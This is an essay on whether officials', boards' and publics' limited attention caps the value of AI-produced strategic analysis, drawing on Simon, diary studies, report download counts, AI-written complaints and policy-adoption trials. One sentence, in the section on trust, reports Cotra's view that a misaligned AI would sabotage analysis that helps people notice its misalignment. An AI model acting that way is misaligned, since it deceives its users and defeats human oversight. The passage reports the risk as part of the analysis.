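# Human attention as the limit on using AI strategic analysis

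## The argument and the terms it uses

Strategic analysis consists of forecasts, policy options, threat assessments and advice meant to improve an important decision. Governments, company boards and AI developers have long paid people to produce it. AI systems now produce it too, and they could produce vastly more during a fast takeoff, a period of months to a few years in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. According to the attention argument, most of the computing power used to produce this extra analysis would be wasted, because the officials, boards and publics who make the decisions can absorb only a limited amount of it.

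Suppose an official has to recommend by noon tomorrow whether to tighten export controls on AI chips, and has one free hour before then. Overnight, an AI system writes a thousand good memos on the question. If each memo takes ten minutes to read, the official can read six. Reading all thousand would take just over four working weeks. If the system wrote two thousand memos, the official would still read six. The second thousand would help only if the extra work made those six better, and much of the dispute is about whether it would.

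### Why anyone has to choose

The computing power in this example is inference compute, which is used to run a trained AI model rather than to train it. Writing memos is the simplest use for it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more ambitious one in *Design sketches* (2026). A user types in a situation and a proposed intervention. The system picks out the main actors and simulates their moves step by step, while another component judges the effects of each move. It repeats this hundreds of times, looks for patterns across the runs, and reports the likely outcomes and the points where a small change would greatly alter the result. Every run uses inference compute, and more runs are always possible. Forethought warns that such tools may need a lot of inference compute and a good deal of the user's time.

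In a fast takeoff, developers would have other uses for the same chips. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed this trade-off in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI. Cotra described a takeoff in which AI goes from automating AI research to being vastly superhuman in about twelve months. Cotra expects that, by default, nearly all AI labour in those months would go into making more and better AI, because a company that diverts its models to other work may lose its lead. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put 100 of them on AI safety. Outside buyers would face higher prices for compute, because a company that sells it gives up the chance to train a stronger model with it.

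AI safety research is only one possible use of any labour a company diverts. Cotra also wants AI systems to find and patch software vulnerabilities, strengthen defences against pandemics, and help people make better collective decisions. Strategic analysis belongs in the last group, and it is useful only if somebody acts on it. An AI system that patches a flaw in a power grid's software makes the grid safer even if no minister hears of it, but a memo on grid security doesn't help until somebody acts on it. When compute is scarce, each unread memo uses compute that could have gone to a patch or an experiment. If compute were free, leaving 994 memos unread would do little harm.

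### Simon on what information consumes

The argument builds on an idea from "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In the essay's central passage, reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, Simon writes that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. He compares this to a world rich in rabbits, which is poor in lettuce because the rabbits eat it.

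Simon also argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, counting the hours they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. The thousand memos are an extreme case of this, since better models keep lowering the cost of writing a memo while reading one takes as much time as before.

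The digital-literacy writer Mike Caulfield recounts another of Simon's examples in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018). A foreign ministry's teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world, so the ministry replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the other people who read the dispatches could cope with the larger volume.

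Simon's essay supplies one premise of the attention argument, but the conclusion about wasted compute needs several more. Simon concluded that people must allocate attention well. This is compatible with wanting much more computing, provided that the computers do the reading, and Simon had a design rule to that effect.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Strategic analysis does good only by changing a decision for the better.
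2. Human decision-makers must absorb the analysis before it can change their decisions.
3. Their attention is limited, and it grows slowly.
4. Beyond a small amount, extra inference compute does not raise the value of what they absorb.
5. A fast takeoff tightens the limit, because it brings more decisions in less time.

Therefore extra inference compute spent on strategic analysis soon earns little.

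No single author makes this whole argument, which is reconstructed here from several sources. Some of the people whose words support a premise would reject the conclusion. Forethought, for example, wants developers and governments to build more AI tools for decision-making.

The opening premise is close to a definition. Decision theorists measure the value of information as the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing without it. If the official would recommend tighter controls whatever the memos said, the memos have no value for that decision, even if they are true. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* makes the point in practical terms: "Even very good tools don't help if nobody uses them". Analysis can also sit in an archive until a crisis comes, train the staff who work on it, or feed into another AI system. These uses still work through a later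 decision by someone or something, so the premise holds if "decision" is defined broadly enough. But the broader the definition, the harder it is to argue that a busy human must absorb the analysis.

Premise 2 concerns that human role, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states it most clearly. The paper predicts that superintelligent advisers will help a great deal, but that good decision-making will still have to wait on "the speed of human brains" and on institutional schedules. This prediction is a judgement and isn't based on measurement. The delay is also partly a matter of choice. A parliament must vote on a treaty because the constitution requires it, but a constitution can change. The premise is secure where law or legitimacy demands a human decision, and elsewhere it holds for as long as people prefer to keep decisions for themselves.

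Simon again has the most useful account of the limit on attention, in a lecture to the American Economic Association, *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*. Simon (1978) wrote that a government can do many routine things at once, because separate departments fight fires, pave roads and collect refuse. When it makes important new policies, however, it attends to only one or a few matters at a time, and everything else waits on the agenda, however pressing. A government can fix a shortage of firefighters by hiring more, but hiring does much less for a cabinet that has to agree on one position.

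Human attention is limited, and it also grows slowly. Forethought estimates that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, the product of a 2.5-fold growth in the hardware available for inference and a tenfold gain in the efficiency of running a model of given ability. Human research effort grows at about 4 per cent a year. Those figures describe research, so they are only a rough guide to the growth in memos and in ministers' capacity to read them. If anything, they overstate the growth in that capacity, because the number of ministers barely grows. Suppose an official can read one in ten of the relevant memos this year. At those rates, the official could read about one in 240 next year and one in 5,800 the year after.

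Software engineers have already met a similar limit. A team at OpenAI that used the company's coding agent, Codex, to write all of a product's roughly one million lines of code described "human time and attention" as its one truly scarce resource. By June 2026, the heaviest users inside OpenAI, those at the 99th percentile, each regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work per day, which is more than anyone could watch. They presumably keep ordering that much because even the sixtieth hour is worth something to them.

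Premise 4, the most doubtful of the five, is needed because premises 1 to 3 limit how much analysis people absorb but not how good it is. An official who can read six memos might read six ordinary ones, or six that an AI system has chosen from a thousand, checked against every available source and rewritten twenty times. The limit on reading also limits the value of the analysis only if this extra work soon stops improving the six memos.

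Simon comes closest to supplying the missing step. In 1978 he told economists that where attention is scarce, information "may be an expensive luxury", because it can draw people from what is important to what is unimportant. Early management information systems flooded executives with trivial data until the executives learned to ignore them. This is evidence against providing more information, but not against providing better information. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that strategic tools will keep rewarding ever larger amounts of inference compute, and worries that the richest actors would then outmanoeuvre everyone else. If that happened, premise 4 would be false.

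The example of the OpenAI users is inconclusive because, unlike most policy, code can be run to see whether it works, without anyone reading all of it. Forethought cites this access to ground truth as part of the reason coding agents are so good. A strategy for the next two years of relations with China cannot be tested this way, so people have to do more of the checking. Forecasting is somewhere in between, since its questions eventually resolve.

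On premise 5, Forethought argues that technology would speed up while people and their institutions largely would not, so human decision-making "would struggle to keep up". It illustrates this by imagining the last hundred years of change happening in ten. The conclusion about diminishing returns could hold without a takeoff, but a takeoff changes how early returns start to fall and how serious it is to misjudge when that happens.

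The conclusion concerns only the marginal return, which is the improvement in decisions from one more unit of compute, so the first few memos could still be extremely valuable. The five premises don't determine whether "soon" in the conclusion means after ten dollars of compute or ten million.

### Attention and its neighbours

In this argument, an attention budget is the number of hours of focused thought that a person or body can give to a set of decisions in a given period. Scholars often use "attention" more broadly. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien quote the management theorist William Ocasio, who uses it to cover "noticing, encoding, interpreting, and focusing of time and effort". If attention includes all of that, almost any failure to use analysis counts as a failure of attention, and the argument becomes true almost by definition.

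Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who discussed Simon's paper at the 1971 session, divided the process of paying attention into stages. In Caulfield's summary, a person has to recognise what deserves notice, keep track of it, interpret it, decide on a response, carry out the response and learn from the result. Any of these stages can fail, and more free time would fix only some of the failures. Four other shortages are easy to mistake for a shortage of attention.

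Calendar time is a separate limit from attention. A minister with an empty diary cannot finish a ninety-day public consultation in a week, and one whose deadline is three months away may have no free hours before then. Forethought's remark about human brains and institutional schedules combines the two limits, but they have different remedies. Clearing the diary or appointing a deputy makes more attention available, while only a change in the rules or the deadline gives more calendar time.

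People can fail to understand a text no matter how long they spend reading it. The economist Martin Shubik, also on the 1971 panel, remarked that it is easy to swindle unwary people by giving them financial details and footnotes they do not understand. An official with no technical training could spend a weekend reading a paper about securing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, and still be no better able to choose between two security plans. More hours might help a little, but a good tutor would help more, and an AI system might be able to fill that role.

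Forethought expects trust to be a central challenge for tools of this kind. Distrust is sometimes justified. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals that conflict with those of its users, would have a reason to sabotage any work that made people more clear-headed, because they might then notice the misalignment. The obvious remedy is verification, which means checking that an analysis is correct and honest before relying on it. Verification takes hours, so people may appear to distrust an analysis when they lack the attention to check it.

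Authority to act is another separate concept. *AI as Strategist*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2025), presents a mathematical model of AI as a corporate strategist. The model separates the quality of an analysis from people's confidence in it, their agreement with it, and the formal power to impose it. It assumes that AI does best where data are plentiful and has trouble getting people to believe its analysis where a decision rests on judgement. These assumptions lead to the counterintuitive result that AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. The result is deduced from the assumptions and is not a finding about real firms. If the assumptions hold, AI would have trouble getting people to believe its analysis in a fast takeoff, because the largest decisions would have few precedents and rest heavily on judgement.

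The binding constraint is the shortage that currently limits the result. Attention is the binding constraint if giving the decision-maker ten more free hours, and changing nothing else, would improve the decision.

An official may have read every memo and still not believe them. A thousand more memos from the same source would not help. Whether the ten hours of attention would help depends on the reason for the disbelief. If the official had no time to check the sources, the hours would go on checking, and attention was the constraint after all. If the official thinks the developer has tilted its model towards its own commercial interests, more private reading won't help much, but an independent audit or a public record of past forecasts might. Both can use a lot of compute, so extra inference could be valuable in this case if someone uses it to make the analysis checkable rather than to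 produce more of it.

An official may have read the memos and believe them but be unable to act, because the decision belongs to, say, a legislature or a chief executive in another country. Ten free hours would not give the official that authority. In the strict sense, the analysis has not yet reached a decision-maker, meaning a person or body with authority to act. The official's best move is probably to take the case to whoever has that authority, but that person is busy too, so attention becomes the limit again.

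Both cases concern absorbing an analysis, which means taking it in well enough that it can change a decision, not just receiving or reading it. Attention is necessary for absorption, but the disbelieving official shows that it is not sufficient. Unread memos and ignored advice are therefore weak evidence for the attention argument until someone has ruled out the other explanations.

### Where the three replies aim

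People who propose to have AI summarise the analysis deny premise 4. If the extra compute goes into finding, checking and polishing the one page the official most needs, the official gets more out of the free hour than before, so the compute is useful.

People who favour delegating to trusted intermediaries deny premise 2. An intermediary, which may be a person, an institution or an AI system, reads the analysis and passes on a judgement, so the official no longer has to read the thousand memos or even the six.

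The remaining reply is to concentrate on the few decisions that matter. Its defenders can accept premise 3 as written but deny that attention is short for those decisions. An official with forty hours and forty decisions has an hour for each, but if only two matter much, the official can spend twenty hours on each of those. This also weakens premise 5, since a takeoff that doubles the number of decisions an official faces need not double the number that matter.

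## How much analysis officials, boards and publics take in

Nobody publishes good figures on how long senior decision-makers spend taking in analysis. Researchers have instead measured how busy these people are, whether their staff think they have time to deliberate, how often people download reports, and how closely the public follows the news. These are all imperfect proxies for how much analysis people take in, and a few of the most quoted figures measure something else.

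### Officials and legislators

The best diary evidence comes from business. For *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School had the assistants of 27 chief executives log their bosses' time in 15-minute blocks for 13 weeks. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average and spent 72 per cent of that time in meetings. They had about 17 hours a week alone, mostly in stretches of an hour or less, and they used some of that time for email. They ran large companies and had volunteered for the study, so they are only a proxy for ministers. Ministers also have to deal with votes, broadcasters and constituents, so they are unlikely to have more free time.

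The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan group that advises members of the US Congress on running their offices, surveyed 184 senior congressional staffers. Roll Call's *Congress Is Broken and Staff Members Know Why* (2017) covered the resulting report on its release, and Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* reprints some of the answers. Sixty-seven per cent of the staffers thought it very important that members have "adequate time and resources to understand, consider and deliberate policy and legislation", but only 6 per cent were very satisfied that members did, and 62 per cent were dissatisfied. By contrast, 55 per cent were satisfied with the knowledge and skills of congressional staff.

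That gap suggests that they worry more about time than about talent, but the question combines time with resources, so a staffer who wants a bigger research budget would give the same answer as one who wants a lighter schedule. It also measures satisfaction rather than hours. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) presents a later round, for which the foundation invited more than 2,700 senior staffers between August and November 2023. Only 138 responded, about one in twenty, and staffers with a grievance may well have been more likely to respond. According to The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship*, 81 per cent of them said that Congress was not functioning as a democratic legislature should. But many measures of its capacity had improved since a similar survey in early 2022, so the surveys don't support the claim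 that legislators' attention is getting steadily scarcer.

American presidents are an extreme case, because thousands of intelligence analysts compete for the attention of one reader. The President's Daily Brief is a short daily intelligence digest for the president and a few officials the president chooses. Its form changes to suit each president. George W. Bush took it with an oral briefing most mornings, Barack Obama read it on a tablet, and Donald Trump prefers to hear it. In May 2025, Politico counted 12 of these briefings on Trump's schedule since his January inauguration, fewer than one a week. The count excludes what aides told him in conversation, which could be a lot.

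The most famous item in the brief's history, dated 6 August 2001 and headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", was about a page and a half long. The 9/11 Commission counted it as the 36th item on Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda that year. The president was therefore getting slightly more than one short item a week on a subject that whole teams of analysts followed. This suggests how little analysis reaches the top of government, even when the subject is urgent and analysts produce a lot of it.

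### Who opens official reports

In August 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres briefed member states on a review of the tasks they had given the organisation (Cyprus Mail, *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read*, 2025). The previous year, the UN system had supported 27,000 meetings of 240 bodies, and its secretariat had produced 1,100 reports, a fifth more than in 1990. The top 5 per cent of reports were each downloaded more than 5,500 times, while one in five got fewer than 1,000 downloads. Guterres added that downloading a report doesn't necessarily mean reading it.

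An ambassador who gave each of those 1,100 reports half an hour would spend more than ten hours a week on them. There are also some 74 meetings a day, and no delegation tries to read every report and attend every meeting. The download figures are not clearly bad news. A thousand downloads is about five for every member state, which might be plenty for a report on a narrow mandate that three or four diplomats in each mission handle.

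An older working paper, Doemeland and Trevino's *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (2014), reported starker numbers for the World Bank. More than 31 per cent of the bank's policy reports had never been downloaded, and almost 87 per cent had never been cited. About 13 per cent had been downloaded at least 250 times. According to a summary of the paper on the document-sharing site RELAYTO, 517 of 1,611 reports had no downloads between 2008 and 2012, and 25 had more than a thousand.

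The World Bank's figures look much worse than the UN's, in which four in five reports pass 1,000 downloads, but the two bodies counted different things over different periods. According to the World Bank study, many of its reports were never meant for a large audience. Some answered a specific technical question or helped to design a loan. The people who needed such a report probably received it by email before it went online, so a download count would miss them.

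The finding reached many more people than most of the reports in the sample did. In a World Bank blog post, someone who had come across the working paper recalls tweeting the 31 and 87 per cent figures to 40 followers, and other users then shared them. People who would never have opened the paper learned its one memorable statistic, mostly without the caveat.

The number of readers is also a poor measure of a report's value, because one reader can be enough. Devex's *World Bank data* recounts how Bill Gates approached William Foege, an epidemiologist who had helped eradicate smallpox, and got a reading list from him. The list included the World Bank's 1993 *World Development Report*, on health in poorer countries. Gates read the report and went on to donate $1 billion for vaccinations.

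If one report in 1,600 had an effect of that size and the rest had none, the average report would have moved more than $600,000, and the download table would look the same. Nobody knows how common such cases are. This one is famous because it is rare, and Gates might have funded vaccines anyway after talking to Foege. Still, it shows that low readership does not prove a report did no good. This report mattered because someone Gates trusted picked it out for him, and Gates had a billion dollars to give.

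Low readership is therefore weaker evidence for the attention argument than its defenders might hope. It does show that institutions keep producing reports long after the average report has stopped attracting readers.

### Boards

Company directors have less time to take in analysis than ministers do, because for most of them the board is a part-time job. In surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, directors have for years estimated that each board seat takes roughly 250 hours a year, or about five hours a week, including meetings and travel. Board papers at large companies commonly run to more than 200 pages a meeting. At two minutes a page, a 200-page pack takes nearly seven hours to read, and eight such packs a year take a little over fifty.

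So a conscientious director can read everything. The difficulty is what the pack contains: accounts, audit, executive pay, litigation, appointments. If a tenth of the 250 hours goes to the large strategic questions, the director has 25 hours a year for them, less than a chief executive works in three days at the height of a crisis. (The tenth is a guess. A board in the middle of a merger would spend far more.)

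AI developers do not publish how many hours their directors work or what they read. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. By her account, nobody had told the directors, so more time to read would not have helped. When a board depends on management for its information, what management chooses to pass on may limit the board before reading time does. An AI system that could search the company's own records for the directors might help such a board more than any amount of strategic analysis from outside.

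### Publics

Voters collectively make decisions too, and the economist Anthony Downs offered a theory of why they take in so little analysis in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about policy takes time, and the benefit to a voter depends on the tiny chance that one vote decides the election. A sensible person may therefore choose not to learn, which economists call rational ignorance.

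Reading up on an election is worth a voter's time if *p* × *q* × *B* exceeds the value of that time, where *p* is the chance that a single vote decides the result, *q* is the chance that the reading changes that vote for the better, and *B* is the value of the better result to the voter. If *p* is one in ten million, *q* is one in twenty and *B* is £10,000, the product is five thousandths of a penny. Making the analysis free or brilliant would barely change the comparison, because reading it would still take an evening and *q* cannot rise above one.

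The calculation changes for voters who care about other people. If the better result is worth £100 to each of fifty million citizens, *B* becomes £5 billion and the same evening of reading is worth £25. Ignorance may therefore not be rational for a public-spirited voter when a policy's stakes are very high. Downs's theory describes voters who count only their own gains, but many people vote and follow politics for reasons he left out, such as duty or enjoyment.

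Even so, survey respondents look more like Downs's voter than the public-spirited one. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on answers from 97,520 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. In 2026, 42 per cent said they sometimes or often avoid the news, the same as in 2025 and up from 29 per cent in 2017. In the 46 markets with comparable data, the share who call themselves very or extremely interested in news fell from 59 per cent in 2021 to just under 46 per cent in 2026. A quarter of respondents are now casual users, up from 16 per cent in 2021. Casual users typically look at news once a week and have little or no interest in it.

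Important news does not reliably reverse this. Avoidance rose by 7 points in Denmark and 9 in Norway in a survey that was in the field while the crisis over Greenland's future escalated, which the Reuters Institute thinks probably contributed. (Norwegians also had two royal scandals to get away from.)

The public gives little attention to public affairs because people choose to use their time on other things. According to the same overview, people spend four to five hours a day on their smartphones. A citizen who moved a tenth of that to public affairs would gain around three hours a week for them, which is more than some ministers can find for a single question. In principle, a better product could win back some of the public's attention, but ministers are limited by the length of the day, which no product can change.

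So far, AI chatbots have mainly given more news to people who already got plenty. Ten per cent of respondents used one for news each week in 2026, up from 7 per cent, and 38 per cent of those users belong to the group that the institute calls news lovers, compared with 22 per cent of all respondents. Users most liked being able to ask follow-up questions. Fewer people trust chatbots' answers on news (20 per cent) than trust news in general (37 per cent).

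In a 2024 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, about two thirds of American adults could name all three branches of their government. Someone who can't may still vote sensibly by following a party or newspaper they trust, but they are unlikely to absorb a detailed comparison of two AI licensing regimes, however well an AI system writes it.

### What AI adds to the reading load

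AI also makes it easier to write to officials, and the extra messages use up the attention of the people who have to reply. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services where this might be happening. They used language models to search 12 countries and found 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if the government body or a reputable source had attributed a change in demand to AI, and a human reviewer checked each one. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and officials had made the attribution in 58 of them.

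Submissions became longer and more complicated in nine cases in ten and more numerous in six in ten, with half the cases showing both. Some letters in German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. The three researchers make no causal claim, and some of their data series start to rise before ChatGPT existed. They judge the strain on governments to be moderate so far.

Press accounts are more alarming. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Guardian* investigation, cites an association of local government lawyers in Britain as saying that most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and that one ran to about 200 pages. A senior caseworker for a member of parliament said that about half of the office's email involved AI, and a union reported that caseloads had at least doubled in some members' offices. Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume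 and complexity’ of staff workload* (2026) describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted messages to Newport City Council in Wales.

The people giving this testimony deal with the messages themselves, so they can see things that a count of cases would miss, but they are also likely to feel the load keenly. The counts are less dramatic. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, a figure the Chinese article also mentions, but this was only 5 per cent above the previous peak. The rise across UK government bodies is larger, from just under 15,000 freedom of information requests a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025, according to Local Government Lawyer, which suspects a link with AI but calls AI's share uncertain. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates these requests, says only that AI "may explain" the rise, in guidance quoted by The MJ.

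Two widely repeated figures show how official statistics can change by the time they reach a headline. According to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the story, complaints to Britain's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000, and complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rose fivefold over the same period.

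The first of these appears to count something else, because the Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25* gives 7,082 as its number of determinations, meaning decisions it reached after investigating a complaint. This number measures the ombudsman's output, which can rise because more people complain or because the ombudsman has hired more investigators. In the second case, the rise is evidence of more official attention, not of a shortage. The starting point also looks wrong. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) puts the equivalent figure for 2022–23 at 5,000, which makes the rise 42 per cent.

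That briefing compares six British ombudsman schemes, whose caseloads grew by 16 to 42 per cent in two years. Three of the six had noticed more complaints written with AI. The briefing lists AI third among the causes of the growth, after failings in public services and greater public awareness of the schemes, but describes the causes as not yet well understood. Four of the schemes upheld between 71 and 86 per cent of the complaints they decided, so an official who skipped those complaints to save time would have missed real failures.

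The American figure is sound. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) records 1,657,600 complaints in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, a fourfold rise in two years. But 88 per cent of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports, and the total had almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The CFPB lists credit repair firms and social media influencers ahead of AI tools in explaining the surge.

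The bureau kept up with the complaints. It forwarded nine in ten to the companies, nearly always within a day, and by March 2026 only 0.03 per cent were still waiting for it to act. It could do this because it passes most complaints on automatically and the companies have to write the replies. The six million complaints took up very little of financial policymakers' attention. But the volume made the complaints harder to learn from. The bureau now says that it cannot rely on the data as a picture of what consumers experience, which makes the data less useful for strategic analysis.

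A smaller example also shows that a large volume of text can take little attention to absorb. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a go-kart track that was about to lose its lease and asked its fans to write to the council. With AI's help they sent 3,682 submissions, totalling 345,000 words, and the operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, it would take about three working days. Forty-five days would allow nearly six minutes for each submission, which averaged only 94 words, so the estimate makes sense only if staff must also log, sort and perhaps answer every one. Almost all the submissions backed the track, so a councillor could get the message from a one-sentence summary.

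Where officials have no legal duty to answer, they can stop reading. Schmitz and colleagues found that authorities in Germany and Japan had dismissed consultation responses in batches, and that Japanese authorities had also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. In a quarter of the 84 cases, governments had brought in AI tools of their own. Dismissing responses in batches saves officials time but also discards any new points the responses made.

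Caseworkers and clerks well below ministerial level handle most complaints and consultation responses, which are not strategic analysis. This work matters here because in small offices the same staff often handle both. In a legislator's office, a handful of people answer constituents, read briefings and decide what the legislator should see. If constituents' emails take twice as long, those people have less time for their other work.

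### One official's week

These figures are enough for a rough attention budget for one senior official, such as a minister or agency head. The length of the working week and the share spent in meetings are based on Porter and Nohria's study of chief executives, with some allowance either way. The other two shares are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured them. They are the share of time alone left after email, signatures and papers for the next meeting, and the share of meeting time spent on briefings about strategic questions.

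| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (hours) | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| Share in meetings, calls and travel | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Hours alone | 11 | 18 | 28 |
| Share of time alone left for strategic reading | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| **Hours of strategic reading** | **1.1** | **4.5** | **11.2** |
| Share of meeting time spent on strategic briefing | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| **Hours of strategic briefing** | **0.9** | **4.2** | **8.4** |
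| **Weekly attention budget (hours)** | **2.0** | **8.7** | **19.6** |

The central estimate is just under nine hours a week, about half of it reading and half listening. If each memo takes ten minutes, the reading half is enough for 27 memos. Dividing the full total among ten live questions would give each 52 minutes. The low estimate is for an official who goes from one meeting to the next and reads six memos a week, and the high estimate is for one who strictly limits appointments.

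The tenfold spread between the low and high estimates comes mostly from the two shares that had to be assumed, and hardly at all from the length of the working week. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants officials to absorb more analysis, since a private office can change how a minister divides the week. The spread also means that any single figure for an official's attention, including the nine hours given here, is likely to be off by a factor of two or so in either direction.

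Some of the time in this budget is too fragmented for difficult analysis. The executives Porter and Nohria studied had most of their time alone in short stretches, and twenty minutes between meetings is enough to read a memo but not to think through a treaty. The table also covers only the official's own hours. Advisers read too, and their reading informs the official's decision if they pass on the right parts.

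AI-written correspondence could also reduce strategic reading. Suppose it takes up one extra hour a week of the central official's time alone in this budget. Because email and urgent papers come first, strategic reading would fall from 4.5 hours to 3.5, and the official would read 21 memos a week instead of 27.

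## Whether attention or something else keeps analysis from being used

An official with time to read 27 memos a week may still act on none of them. The official may stand to lose by acting, distrust whoever wrote the memos, or already be too sure of the answer for a memo to change their mind. The department may also have no routine for turning a recommendation into a decision. In these cases premise 3 would still be true, because attention would still be limited, but freeing more of it would achieve little.

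Economists have tested some of these explanations on real officials, mostly with cheap and uncontroversial policies.

### Mayors who listened for 45 minutes

In late 2016, Brazil's newly elected and re-elected mayors travelled to Brasília for a training convention. There, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested what happens when politicians hear about research. From 1,818 mayors of towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people, they invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor explained the letters, showed a template and went through studies in which such letters had made more people pay on time. Going meant missing other training or a chance to network, and 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors went.

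Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received an invitation phoned the towns. In the control group, 31.7 per cent of respondents said their town sent reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Mayors who attended and their tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work.

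This is good evidence that attention matters. On the central estimate, one more town adopted the letters for every ten mayors who attended, and attending took those ten about seven and a half hours combined. A written version of the material seems to have reached far fewer mayors. The researchers emailed a link to a policy brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and few clicked on it.

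But attention was not enough for most of these mayors. About 68 towns in 100 would not have sent reminders without the session, and the session changed the policy of roughly ten of them. The other 58 mayors gave the research 45 minutes and their towns still sent no letters. (This assumes that the mayors who attended were otherwise like the rest. In fact they were somewhat younger and better educated.)

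Electoral incentives don't seem to explain the difference. Term-limited mayors were about as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as mayors who could seek re-election, although the estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise. It is also unclear how much the research itself contributed, because Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a plain recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. If so, the mayors needed to spend 45 minutes thinking about tax reminders, and a better analysis would have added little.

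### Cities that dropped what they had tested

The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services, helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019. In a typical trial, a city sent some residents a simpler letter about an unpaid fine and checked whether more of them paid. City staff helped design each trial, and the city's lawyers and communications staff had usually approved the wording before the trial began. Afterwards the team gave city leaders a short report and a presentation. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos then spent a year contacting every department involved to ask whether it had kept using what it had tested.

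Only 27 per cent of the trials led to adoption, and the results of the trial made little difference. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25 per cent of those that had done no good or had backfired. Whether the city had already been sending that kind of message before the trial mattered far more. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but in only 6 of the 52 where the message was new. Before publishing, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, most of them researchers, to predict the results. They expected adoption rates for existing and new messages to differ by 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55.

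DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. A city that mails a tax notice every year already has somebody assigned to mail it, and changing the wording takes almost no extra work. If the letter was created for the trial, somebody has to decide to send it again and find staff to do so. When a city did not adopt a new message, it sent nothing at all after the trial. The cost of postage does not explain the gap, which was nearly the same for online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities do not explain it either, because it also appeared between trials in the same city.

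The staff had absorbed the findings, so more reading time would not have helped them much. Years later, several of them said they remembered the results of their trial, and in 14 of 15 cases they were right, although people who had forgotten would have been less likely to volunteer an answer.

A shortage of attention among their bosses is harder to rule out. DellaVigna and colleagues asked two groups of city employees what would most help a city to adopt a successful message. One group had worked on trials of successful messages that their cities never adopted, and the other had taken no part in the trials. Both ranked "prioritization from key decision-makers" first, above money, training and extra staff, and rated reminders and stronger evidence lowest. The first answer is what we would expect if, as Simon argued, a government can take up only a few new matters at a time. But a mayor could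 make a letter a priority in ten minutes, and the staff would then need many more hours to send it. The low rating for reminders also suggests that the leaders had not simply forgotten. Giving mayors more free time might have led cities to adopt a few of these letters, but more reports on how well the letters worked probably would not have.

Better evidence did seem to matter once a routine was in place. Among the 21 trials of existing messages, adoption was 45 per cent when the result was not statistically significant and 90 per cent when it was. The sample is small, but DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed the Brazilian data. The session appeared about ten times as persuasive in towns that already sent a reminder letter, although a different model also fits those data. If the pattern is real, the same analysis can be very useful or almost useless, depending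 on whether it proposes a change to something an office already does.

### What policymakers already believe

People can also read a study carefully and hardly change their minds. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compare officials with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In the simplest case,

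new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study's result − old estimate),

where *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points and a study finds 5. If the official is exactly as uncertain as the study, *k* is a half and the new estimate is 4. If the official's variance is only a quarter of the study's, *k* is a fifth and the estimate rises to just 3.4. Some reluctance to move is therefore perfectly rational in someone who has good grounds for confidence.

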